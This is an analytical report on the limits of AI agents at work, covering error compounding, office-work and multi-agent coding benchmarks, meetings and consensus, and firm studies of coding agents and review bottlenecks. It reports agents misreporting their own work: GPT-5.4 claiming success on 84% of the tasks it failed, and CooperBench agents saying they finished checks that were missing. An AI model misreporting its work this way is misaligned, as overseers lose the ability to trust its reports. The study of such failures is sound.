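A simple calculation shows why long projects are difficult. Suppose the weekend phone line takes 15 steps, from counting the Saturday calls to writing the new rota, and each step depends on the one before. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, and never corrects an error, the chance that all 15 are right is

0.9^15 ≈ 0.21.

An agent that looks reliable at every step would therefore finish a project without errors only about one time in five. If it got each step right 99% of the time, the chance would be 86%.

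The calculation changes if the agent can go back and repair its mistakes. Let *s* be the chance that a step is right the first time, and *c* the share of errors that the agent later finds and fixes, along with everything that depended on them. The chance that all *n* steps end up right is then

(s + (1 − s) × c)^n.

For 15 steps at 90% each, this gives:

| Share of errors repaired (c) | Chance that a step ends up right | Chance that all 15 end up right |
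|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 74% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 86% |

Fixing half of the errors more than doubles the chance that the finished project has none, even though the agent is no better at any step on the first try.

In a forensic project in *DeliverBench*, Opus 5 scored zero on the second step because it failed to submit a workbook of bank transactions. During the third step, it noticed the workbook was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows, from data it had kept, so that the later analysis had something to refer to. It finished with 84.1 points, the highest score of any agent on that project. In the version without repair, the missing workbook would have ruined all the later work.

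Agents have to notice an error before they can repair it, and they often don't. AutomationBench tests tasks that run across several business programs, such as email and customer records. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* refers to an analysis of older models in which GPT-5.4 had reported success in 84% of the tasks it failed. Hong found that models prefer their own work, which could also keep them from noticing errors. Comparing files also misses some mistakes, because an agent can copy the same wrong figure into all of them.

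A partial repair may be little better than none. The agent in the financial investigation recorded the correct payment, but its calculations still used the old one. New information causes another problem, which the formula leaves out. A step that was right on Monday can become wrong on Thursday when the client changes the requirements. The agent then has to revise that step, so the chance of an error no longer depends only on how well it did each step the first time.

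The formula can also be too pessimistic, because it treats the steps as independent. If an agent gets every step right in half of its projects and 80% of the steps right in the other half, its average is still 90%, but it would complete about 52% of the projects without an error, even with no repair. A firm that could tell the two kinds apart would delegate the projects the agent gets fully right and keep people on the rest.

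### What the tests leave out

In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026), Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of Epoch AI examined benchmarks that try to measure the economic value of AI's work. According to the summary on Longterm Wiki, they expect progress on these benchmarks to go together with practical usefulness, but consider the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation.

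The tests described here support that objection. Before a GDPval task or a freelance project begins, somebody has found the client, agreed on what the client wants, collected the files and decided what counts as finished. If the weekend phone line were set up as a test like these, the agent would be given the call figures and wage costs and would only have to draft the proposal, without ever meeting the head of marketing.

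*DeliverBench*, which came out nine months later, addresses part of the objection because its agents receive new material and have to revise their work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scheduled releases and prepared roles don't fully capture open-ended conversations with clients or live business decisions. The simulated client answers from a fixed set of facts and is available when the schedule requires it. The agent can't choose to call a meeting when two departments seem to want different things.

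Some newer tests also examine whether an agent raises problems it wasn't asked about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives agents 50 simulated tax cases with incomplete instructions and conflicting records. In one case, a woman who had moved out of her apartment in August 2024 asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An agent correctly answered that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which a careful adviser would have told her in case the sale fell through.

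How people use AI at work is consistent with the view that these tests measure only part of a job. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* cites the group's own polling, which found that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for part of a task. Epoch would take a change in that pattern as a warning of greater disruption to jobs.

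## What meetings are for, and whether agents can reach agreement

Tests of office work usually end when the agent hands over a document. At the furniture shop, the proposal for the weekend phone line would then go to the budget meeting, where other people have to accept it. Agents can already do some of the work of that meeting, such as supplying figures. They can't give the finance director's approval unless the shop lets them, and tests of agent teams provide little evidence about whether agents could settle a dispute over money.

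### An hour at the budget meeting

The head of customer service reports that 220 customers call on Saturdays, and the department heads discuss whether answering them is worth the wages. The head of marketing wants the same money for an autumn campaign, but offers to give up a quarter of it if the phone line starts in November. The finance director approves a smaller sum than proposed. Everyone hears the decision, so nobody can later claim they didn't know about it.

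| Function of the meeting | At the shop | What an agent mainly lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing context | Reporting the Saturday calls | Information that nobody recorded or that its owner won't release |
| Forming a judgment | Deciding whether the line is worth its cost | Some of the ability, and some of the information behind an experienced person's opinion |
| Bargaining between interests | Marketing gives up part of its campaign | Information about what each side would accept, and authority to concede anything |
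| Giving consent | The finance director approves the sum | Authority |
| Making sure everyone knows that everyone agreed | All the department heads hear the approval | Little, provided that people read its messages and reply |

Agents can already do most of what sharing context requires. In SlackBench, the best agent answered questions about a project's messages almost as well as people did. The TASTE results on research proposals suggested that judgment is harder for them.

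Giving consent requires authority. The finance director could let an agent approve every expense below $500, and the agent would then have that authority even if it judged expenses poorly. An agent therefore lacks authority only as long as the people who hold it choose to keep it to themselves.

The last function of a meeting is to create what economists call common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the decision, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose an agent emails the decision to each department head. They may all read it, but the warehouse manager can't tell whether marketing has, and may hesitate to hire staff for a phone line that marketing could still oppose. The agent can fix much of this by asking everyone to confirm and showing the confirmations to the whole group. But people sometimes confirm messages they haven't read, and in a meeting their colleagues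 might have noticed that someone looked doubtful.

### The consensus argument

Empiricrafting's *The Consensus Bottleneck* argues that automating a firm may take much longer than automating its code. It starts from the claim that meetings exist so that people with a stake in a decision can gather context, judge it and agree on what to do. The essay accepts that AI could in principle make such judgments, perhaps better than people do, but gives two other reasons why people will stay involved.

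One is that firms serve human preferences. A firm's owners are human, and so are the customers at the end of its supply chain. The essay argues that somebody has to ask these people what they want until AI can predict it with very high accuracy.

This standard is probably too strict, because managers also guess wrong about what customers want, and an agent would only have to guess as well as they do. It can sometimes run a test instead of guessing, such as showing the new address page to half the shop's visitors and counting how many of them still phone. The argument works better for preferences that people form only when they face a choice. The owners may not know how much profit they would give up for a better reputation until they have to decide whether to pay for the phone line. In that case, an agent has no settled preference to predict beforehand.

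The essay's other reason is that firms are political structures in which many people can block a decision. Even replacing the AI model behind one product feature can require many people's consent, so code that takes a day to write may take months to reach customers. As long as these people remain in their positions, they have to attend the meetings, read the documents and learn that the others agree.

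Suppose six people can block the phone line, and each has an independent 90% chance of accepting it. The chance that all six accept is

0.9^6 ≈ 0.53.

If an agent improves the proposal enough to raise each person's chance of agreeing to 95%, the chance that they all agree rises to about 74%. So a better draft helps when people object to its faults. It helps less with the head of marketing, who objects to losing the money and would lose it even under a perfect draft. Real objections also aren't independent, since one department head who speaks up may encourage the others.

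The argument about vetoes is the stronger of the two because it doesn't depend on any weakness in AI models. But it applies to firms as they are now organized. Empiricrafting predicts that new firms that need less agreement will take over many markets, and suggests that managers might send agents to meetings in their place.

### Do most meetings only pass on information?

A reader commenting on the essay disputes its starting point, believing that more meetings share context than make decisions, and that AI should help a lot with the ones that share context. The reader says that if everyone had an AI assistant and the assistants exchanged information, nobody would need to sit through a weekly review to learn what their colleagues were doing. The reader accepts the rest of the argument, but adds that politics and power will lead people to insist on making some decisions they should leave to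 AI.

The best evidence on what happens in meetings comes from *Meetings* (Deming, Løken and colleagues, 2026), the Norwegian study that found meetings take 12% of working hours. It combines a survey of more than 9,000 workers with official records of their pay and employers. The study compares meetings to broccoli because both are widely disliked but probably good for us.

*Meetings cost NOK 230 billion a year* (Folkestad, 2026), an article from the Norwegian business school where three of the researchers work, reports that employees spend an average of 4.7 hours a week in meetings, and one in five spends more than eight. Most of that time goes to planning, problem-solving, sharing information and coordinating projects. The commenter is therefore right that passing on information is a major use of meetings, but planning and problem-solving also need judgment, and often someone's consent.

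Agents could still save firms a lot of money by replacing only the meetings that pass on information. The study estimates that meetings cost about 88,000 Norwegian kroner per employee per year, excluding preparation, travel and follow-up. If a quarter of meeting time only passes on information, which is an assumption and not a finding of the study, replacing it with written updates from an agent could save up to 22,000 kroner per employee a year.

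Some of that saving might mean less training. Employees in workplaces with many meetings report learning more on the job, and contact with experienced colleagues is associated with faster wage growth. Folkestad reports that meetings had the strongest link to later wage growth of all the work activities the researchers examined. A junior analyst who reads an agent's summary of the budget meeting learns what the finance director decided, but doesn't see how the director found the weak figure in the proposal.

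The study can't establish that meetings cause any of this. Firms may invite their most promising employees to more meetings, and those employees would probably have earned more anyway. Firms with high wages and high revenue also hold more meetings, even though an hour of their employees' time costs more. This may be because meetings are useful to them, or because large, complicated businesses need more coordination and also pay well.

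The Irish Times also ran O'Connor's column, under the title *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026). According to a caption there, AI could increase the need for coordination and decisions by producing more output. On this view, agents might take over routine updates while the number of decisions keeps growing.

### Clients who want to talk to a person

Noam Scheiber interviewed white-collar workers about this effect for the New York Times in spring 2026. His article, reposted by QOSHE as *That meeting you hate may stop AI from stealing your job* (2026), describes Dan Sirk, who is the chief marketing officer of two companies. With AI, Sirk can plan a company's marketing message in less than eight hours instead of a week. He can also build a website alone in about a month, which used to take a team of contractors three to six months.

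Sirk planned to join a third company but considered three the limit. The first two jobs required about ten meetings a week, a third would add about five, and a fourth would fill almost the whole week with meetings. AI had made the documents much faster to produce, but each company still wanted a separate hour with its chief marketing officer.

PolicyFly sells software to insurers. In 2024, four or five employees needed an average of six months to set up the software for a new customer. With AI, one employee can now do it in about two weeks. PolicyFly lowered its initial price, demand appeared to rise, and the company grew from 20 employees to 28 in six months. Only two of the new employees are software engineers, while several others set up the software or help customers use it.

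Cory Crosland, PolicyFly's chief executive, doesn't expect to automate the process much further because customers want to deal with a person. They want reassurance that the software will work in different situations and that they have set up their billing properly. Large customers also bring in people from several departments, who have to agree among themselves.

Some of these needs protect human work better than others. An agent could explain the billing rules, and it might test the software on the customer's own policies. It would have more trouble getting the customer's legal and finance departments to agree, since it has no authority over either. Some of the human contact in Scheiber's report serves the worker more than the customer. One employee at the software company Salesforce feared training an AI replacement, so they built closer relationships with customers by visiting them and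 listening to their worries.

Other workers described knowledge that an agent could acquire. A manager at the consulting firm Accenture said that AI often helps make slides, but that the best consultants have learned over many hours of meetings whether a client prefers figures, case studies or personal stories. An agent might learn this from transcripts of those meetings.

Scheiber's examples come from people who have an interest in believing that clients need them, so the examples are better evidence of rising demand for meetings than of what agents can't do. The economist David Deming, who also worked on the Norwegian study, covered a longer period in a 2017 paper. He found that as computers improved, the share of jobs with heavy social interaction grew, while the share that needed a lot of mathematics but little interaction fell. But the computers of that period couldn't hold a conversation,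 so the pattern may not continue with agents that can.

### An agent for an absent colleague

*Speak for Me* (Khan, Kirstein and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 137 recorded meetings to simulate sending an AI agent to a meeting in someone's place. In each meeting, four people played the staff of a company designing a remote control. The researchers removed one participant and had an agent running on GPT-4o speak for that person.

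The agent learned the person's role, knowledge and manner of speaking from the first 60% of the meeting. It then read the rest of the transcript one turn at a time, deciding after each turn whether to speak. The researchers checked whether the agent raised each of the missing participant's ideas at about the right moment. It got no credit for inventing facts or repeating a point somebody had already made.

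An agent that received only instructions and the transcript stayed silent at 51.4% of these opportunities. It responded when someone called its name but often missed less direct invitations. It also sometimes withheld a new point because the group had already mentioned the topic. It recovered 26.1% of the missing person's ideas.

Khan and colleagues then gave the agent a running record of the meeting. The record lists the current topic, the decisions so far, the open questions, each person's position, the points already covered and whose turn it is to speak. The agent also predicts how the conversation will continue and corrects the record when the prediction is wrong. Silence fell to 2.5%, and the share of ideas recovered doubled to 52.2%. A longer stretch of transcript without the record didn't produce the same improvement.

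GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would probably do better. But even a perfect score would leave most of the budget meeting untested, because the people in a recording can't respond to the agent. If it proposes a cheaper battery, they continue as if the real participant had spoken. The experiment tests whether an agent can make the right point at the right time, but not whether it can persuade anyone or tell when to give way.

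The scoring also assumes that a good representative does what the absent person would have done. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) challenges that assumption by distinguishing a delegate, which follows a person's stated preferences, from a trustee, which acts in the person's best interests even when these differ from the stated preferences. Marketing's agent would refuse to give up any of the autumn campaign if it were acting as a delegate, but as a trustee it might trade a quarter of the campaign for support in next year's budget. The head of marketing would have to choose between these roles in advance and set a limit on what the agent could give away.

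### Two agents on one piece of software

Researchers can also test whether agents agree with each other, and the result is easy to check in software. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each agent in a pair had to add a different feature to the same code. The two features were compatible, but adding them usually meant changing the same or closely connected lines. At the furniture shop, one agent might add gift messages to the shipping labels while another adds address changes, and both would edit the code that prints the labels.

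The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time, but neither could see the other's copy. A program then combined their changes and ran the tests for both features. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the leading models of 2025, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. A single agent that built both features succeeded about twice as often.

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts and found three main causes:

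- **Wrong beliefs about the partner (42%).** One agent announced where it would insert its code. The other received the message but continued as if that code wouldn't exist.
- **Broken commitments (32%).** An agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had finished. The check was missing from the combined program.
- **Poor messages (26%).** An agent asked which of two approaches its partner preferred and never received an answer, so both continued on their own assumptions.

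The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but pairs that could communicate did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that couldn't. Messages did help them avoid editing the same lines, especially when an agent stated its plan at the start. Edits conflicted in 29.4% of those cases, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But two agents can agree on who edits which lines and still choose incompatible values for the same setting. Their edits then merge without conflict, but the program fails.

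Larger groups did much worse. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. The sample is small, and these tasks were evidently easier than average.

### How the results changed during 2026

CooperBench (2026) published new results in May using OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Two agents working as equal partners, who could now exchange code through a shared repository, succeeded on 51% of the tasks, compared with 56% for one agent alone. The gap seen in January had almost disappeared, though the shared repository may explain part of the change.

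A team with a leader did better than either, at 61%. One agent built its feature and stopped, while the leader built the other feature, combined the two and tested the result. The team also shared a task list and a notepad, and both seemed to help. In a trial on 50 tasks, the full team succeeded on 31. Without the task list it succeeded on 20 of 48, and without the notepad on 15 of 46. Removing the rules for how the agents should communicate did not hurt performance.

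Equal partners often failed because nobody was responsible for the combined program. In 32% of pairs, both agents submitted identical code because they had copied from each other until they lost one of the two features. Most of the failed programs didn't run. The leader solved many of these problems by deciding alone how the parts should fit, much as a finance director can end a disagreement between departments. The improvement came partly from the agents needing to agree on less.

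*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tested a different approach, in which agents write rules for their own team. When the same problem keeps occurring, an agent proposes a rule, and if the rule is approved, the software that runs the agents enforces it. The study excluded 183 of CooperBench's 652 tasks as faulty. On the remaining 469, two equal partners using this system succeeded on 79.1%, compared with CooperBench's best published results of 59.1% for equal partners and 74.4% for a team with a leader.

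A smaller comparison gives a fairer picture, because every agent in it ran on Claude Opus 4.6:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed, out of 47 |
|---|---|
| Two equal partners, original setup | 13 |
| One agent building both features | 26 |
| Two equal partners with enforced rules | 28 |

In the original setup, two agents working as partners did only half as well as one agent. Enforced rules removed that disadvantage and the pair led by two tasks, but that lead is too small to show that the pair is better than the single agent.

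Agents left to organize themselves do much worse. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) searched 60,045 technical discussions archived from MoltBook, a forum for AI agents, and found only 164 collaborations. Of these, 6.7% succeeded by the study's measure of quality, and the results were significantly worse than those of a single agent. Nobody had given the agents a shared task or a way to divide it, so the figure is a poor guide to what a firm could achieve with an organized team.

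### Dozens of agents on one proof

Results in mathematics look very different. In August 2026 the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng tested whether the company's Claude agents could write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians proved the theorem in the 1990s, but nobody had put the whole proof into a form a computer could check.

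The agents finished in 11 days. Anthropic reports that they worked largely autonomously, wrote 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard concluded that such proofs are now "robust enough to be built upon".

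In October, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* a computer-checked version of an even longer argument. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to check the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. They also found errors in the published proof, most of them minor.

The original proof took people decades. Scientific American put its full length at about 15,000 pages, spread over hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. No one could easily check all of it, so mathematicians had to rely on one another's work. *Big mathematics*, by Remmert and Waldecker, uses the proof's history to examine the role of trust and consensus in such a large collaboration. The agents could rely on a check for much of what the mathematicians had to take on trust.

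### Do machine-checked interfaces explain the difference?

An interface is the point where one part of a project relies on another. In Lean, it is the exact statement of a theorem. Suppose one agent has to prove that an equation has no solutions, and another needs this fact for a later step. The second agent can start at once by writing the statement with a placeholder where the proof should go. When the first agent finishes, Lean checks that its proof establishes that statement.

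This deals with all three failures in CooperBench. A vague message does little harm, because the theorem statement is exact. If an agent breaks a commitment, the placeholder for the unfinished work stays visible, whatever the agent reports. If an agent has a wrong belief about its partner's theorem, the step that uses the theorem won't pass the check. CooperBench also had automatic tests, but they ran only after both agents had stopped, when neither could correct anything.

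Du and colleagues tested more directly whether enforcement matters. They gave new agents rules that earlier teams had developed. One rule required anyone who changed a shared interface to compare it with the written specification and supply up-to-date test results before the change could be added to the product. Agents without the rules passed 25.4% of the tests, agents that could read the rules passed 34.6%, and agents whose software also enforced them passed 41.2%. Enforcement added 6.5 points (95% interval 0.7 to 15.6), less than the agents gained from having the rules in writing.

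In one of their case studies, a team of eight agents with assigned roles but no enforced rules approved 168 pieces of code individually but merged only two of its pull requests into the product. A team that made its own enforced rules approved 118 pieces and merged 76 pull requests. Across all 360 runs, however, even teams with enforced rules fully met only about 20% of the groups of requirements, versus 14% for similar teams without them and 8% for a single agent.

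Checked interfaces therefore plausibly help explain the proofs, but other differences also matter. The mathematicians' agents ran on newer models than the January pairs did. People had already worked out the arguments, and everyone involved agreed on what counted as finished. A computer also can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended, though for a famous theorem, experts have a short statement to inspect at the end.

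A firm could add similar checks to some of its coordination work. The shop's budget software could reject any plan in which the departments' combined spending exceeds the total budget, and the rota software could keep the phone line closed when there aren't enough staff. No program could check marketing's promise to support the phone line next year, because the departments may later disagree about what "support" meant.

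### When the two sides want different things

When agents in CooperBench negotiated successfully, one described two complete ways of dividing the work and the other chose one. But neither agent lost anything by accepting the other's plan, since both features could fit into the program. The agents proving theorems also shared a goal, and the people in the recorded meetings were all designing the same remote control. None of these experiments is a good test of bargaining, in which one side's gain can be the other's loss.

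Scheduling is the easiest part of a meeting to test, because a program can check whether an agent has found an hour when all the department heads are free. If no such hour exists, somebody has to move another appointment, and the agent needs to know whose appointment matters least and who would resent being asked to move one.

A computer can also score bargaining automatically, as long as the people are simulated. Suppose the shop has $100,000 to divide. Marketing would accept no less than $60,000, and customer service needs at least $30,000 for its phone line, so any agreement leaves $10,000 for the two sides to share. If the agent for customer service obtains $36,000, it has won 60% of that surplus. A computer could run thousands of such negotiations overnight and train agents on the results. The methods that worked for code may therefore work better for bargaining than its place in meetings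 suggests.

Training of this kind would still have to assume that each side has a fixed limit. The real head of marketing may not have decided on one, may change it after hearing what the warehouse is getting, and will remember next year who pushed too hard. A convincing test would let agents bargain for real departments over real money, compare their results with those of people negotiating for themselves, and check months later whether both sides had kept the agreement.

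If both departments told a mediating agent their true limits in confidence, it could see at once that an agreement was possible. But marketing has a reason to exaggerate, because a higher stated minimum may bring it more money. If marketing claims to need $75,000, the two minimums add up to $105,000, and the agent will wrongly conclude that the departments can't agree. A more capable agent might suspect the exaggeration, but it would still have to persuade the head of marketing to admit to it.

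## Why faster coding has raised software output by less

New software also needs the agreement of people who can delay it, so writing it faster doesn't speed up its delivery to customers by as much. Studies from 2026 find that coding agents lead firms and developers to write much more code but finish only somewhat more software. The largest study of firms suggests that much of the extra work is delayed at code review.

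### The bottleneck formula

As an illustration, suppose the furniture shop's address feature takes 100 hours: 30 for writing the code, 15 for review and 55 for everything else, such as settling the cut-off and preparing the release. If an agent makes the coding five times as fast, coding time falls from 30 hours to 6 and the total falls to 76. The shop can now finish about 132 such features in the time it used to need for 100.

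More generally, let *s* be the share of the work that speeds up and *k* the number of times faster it becomes. If the original total is 1, the unchanged work still takes 1 − s and the faster work takes s / k. Total speed therefore rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s / k).

With s = 0.3 and k = 5, the factor is 1 / 0.76, a gain of 32%. If coding took no time at all, the factor would be 1 / 0.7, so the gain can never exceed 43%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. An agent that coded 50 times as fast as a person, instead of five times, would raise the gain only from 32% to 42%.

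Faster coding can also create work for reviewers. If review grows from 15 to 20 hours because the changes are longer or contain more faults, the total rises to 81 hours and the gain falls to 23%. If review grew to 39 hours, the shop would gain nothing.

The formula applies only if people can move between steps as needed. Suppose instead that only one developer knows the label-printing code well enough to review it, and that developer has no spare time. Faster coding then adds nothing to output, and unreviewed changes pile up. Review has become a bottleneck, the step that limits total output no matter how fast the other steps are.

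### When AI made developers slower

Early AI tools didn't always speed up coding itself. In a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks, some with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster, according to Dubach.

METR began a new experiment that August with more developers and newer tools, but warned in February that the results were unreliable (METR, 2026), mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that some participants left out tasks they expected AI to speed up. Many also ran agents on several tasks at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measured how much they got done.

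*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across the new data. METR believes the raw data probably understate the true effect, because the missing tasks were often those where developers expected AI to help most. The 2025 slowdown is therefore good evidence of how early-2025 tools affected experienced developers, but it is not a reliable guide to the effect of current agents.

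### Hundreds of firms

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed work from the first line of code to the finished product. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies track their engineering teams. The August version covers 718 firms and about 300 million work events, including code changes, assigned tasks and calendar entries, from January 2021 to March 2026.

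Firms adopted AI tools at different times, and Chen and Stratton used these differences to estimate the tools' effects. Suppose one firm starts using agents in March and another in September. If pull requests rise by 30% at the first firm between March and August, and by 10% at the second, they would attribute roughly 20 percentage points of the first firm's increase to agents. Anything that affected both firms equally, such as a summer lull, cancels out.

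This works only if the firms would have followed similar paths without agents. Chen and Stratton consider that plausible because buying agents involves security checks, legal approval and small trials, and the time these take varies for reasons that probably have little to do with a firm's growth. But the assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just as they were starting a large new product, because they would have written more code anyway.

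In the August version, coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits (saved changes) by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Older AI assistants, which suggest code as a developer types, had much smaller effects. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting completed items in the firms' task-tracking software. Teams close an item once its code is in use. Completed items showed no statistically significant rise after firms adopted agents, and the estimates ruled out a gain above 12%. The items might have become larger, which would hide a rise in output, but the predicted time an engineer would need for each one did not change.

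Chen and Stratton revised the paper on November 14. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the new version extends to August 2026 and finds larger effects. Lines of code rose by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and completed items by 13.7%. The rise in completed items is only borderline significant, but it exceeds the earlier ceiling of 12%. Software Architektur im Stream's *Produktivität mit KI* (2026) confirms that the sample also changed, to 720,542 developers at 655 firms. The larger effects could reflect better agents, more experience with them or a different set of firms.

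The review data help explain why finished work rose less than code. In the August version, reviews took longer, more changes needed revision and reviewers wrote more comments. In the November version, time from submission to approval rose by 56.1% and comments per change by 38.6%. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms also cut labor spent on coding by 22.7% and increased labor spent on review by 43.4%.

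Moving people to code review can help only to a limited extent, because 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code, and new developers need time to learn it.

Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which suggests that reviewers caught many of the extra faults. Woodruff notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that the study has no data on outages.

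The August version found no significant effect of agents on employment. It ruled out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff. The estimate for engineers was much less precise and ruled out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so agents could still have led firms to cut a tenth of their engineers.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) stud​ies individual developers rather than firms. It combines public activity on GitHub, a website that hosts code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. The data cover more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete tasks on their own.

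Developers often start using a new tool when they have a lot to build, so a before-and-after comparison would count work they had already planned as an effect of the tool. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each developer with someone who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They also applied the method to coding tools without AI, to check whether it showed effects where none should exist. The matching can't fully solve the problem, because two developers may have similar activity for 12 weeks even though only one is about to start a large project.

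The estimates shrink as the work gets closer to users:

| What the study counted | Level after adopting all three generations of tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits, the study's main measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. A release is a packaged version of a program that people can install, and it often combines many pull requests. Lines of code rose enormously, but they are a poor measure of progress because an agent can write 500 lines where a careful developer would write 50.

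Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In the standard formula for such a process, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (a × C^−3 + (1 − a) × H^−3)^(−1/3),

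where *C* is the amount of code and *H* the human effort at the next stage, both relative to their starting levels, and *a* is the initial weight of code. Take a = 0.3 for illustration. Five times as much code with the same human effort raises output by 12.5%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 12.6%. With five times the code and 20% more human effort, output rises by 35%. A firm that already has plenty of code therefore gains more from a little extra reviewing than from a faster coding agent.

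Demirer and colleagues also examined whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps rose in Apple's and Google's app stores and in the Chrome browser's store, but changed little on SourceForge, a software download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps never found even a modest audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, but the data don't show which. The data also leave out most of the software that businesses write for themselves or sell to other businesses.

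### A company that ordered output doubled

In June 2025, the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within 12 months, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit what they could spend on AI tools.

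The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The researchers can't attribute the whole increase to AI, because part of it occurred among all developers at the same time. When they compared each developer only with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI use raised output about 1.5 times. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be partly because productive developers use AI more.

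A target like this gives people a reason to split one change into several. He and his colleagues found little sign of that, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But bug fixes rose faster than new features, and the data can't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that agents had introduced.

The larger problem was in review. The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

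The amount of code that no person reviews has grown more than these percentages suggest. Before the change, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. The company now produces about 310 in the time it used to produce 100, and 32% of those have no human review, which is roughly 99, or nine times as many as before.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers usually reverse a change only when it causes an obvious problem, so the measure would miss code that works now but will be hard to modify later.

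### Comparing the three studies

The three studies seem to disagree, with one finding doubled output and another a rise of 13.7%. Much of the disagreement disappears when the same outcomes are side by side:

| Study | Comparison | Pull requests | Finished software | Unknown about value to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodruff's figures from Chen and Stratton's November version | Firms before and after adopting agents | +35.7% | Completed items +13.7%, borderline significant | Whether customers used or wanted what the teams finished |
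| Demirer and colleagues | Developers who adopted AI tools and similar developers a year earlier | +150% | Releases +30% | The value of business and internal software |
| He and colleagues | Developers at one company before and after using AI | +46% to +109% | No measure | Whether the added code was useful to anyone |

The doubling at He and colleagues' company was in pull requests. The other studies found that pull requests rose much faster than finished software, so the company may have delivered far less than twice as much to its customers.

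The remaining differences in pull requests partly reflect who is in each sample. Chen and Stratton count everyone at a firm from the day it adopts agents, including people who rarely use them. If a third of a firm's developers double their pull requests and the rest submit as many as before, the firm's total rises by 33%. Demirer and colleagues count people from the day they start using a tool, and many of them work on public projects where nobody else has to approve a change.

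Management pressure probably affected review more than coding. A study by He and colleagues found only a small change when the company announced its target, and most of the gain came as developers used AI more. But the company counted merged pull requests, which gave it a reason to get changes through review quickly. At the firms Chen and Stratton studied, reviewers responded to extra code by commenting more and taking longer.

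### Have firms had time to adjust?

One explanation is that firms have added agents to a process designed for human coders, which would make the gap temporary. He and colleagues compare this to the computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganized their work. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use its models said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces. As Anthropic's customers, they may be more enthusiastic about AI than most.

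Cautious use may also delay the gains. Jellyfish, commenting on an early version of Chen and Stratton's study, suggests that many firms use AI for old bugs and maintenance instead of important new features. It adds that developers may spend the time they save on better tests or tidier code, which would not show up in a count of finished features.

Evidence is mixed on whether gains grow with time alone. At He and colleagues' company, developers who used AI produced 1.32 times as much after three months, 1.27 times as much after six and 1.41 times as much after nine. How much they used AI mattered more than how long they had had it. Gains also varied with the age of the code, as pull requests rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. A firm with a 15-year-old ordering system may therefore have to rebuild it before agents help much,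 which takes longer than training its staff.

### Can agents take over code review?

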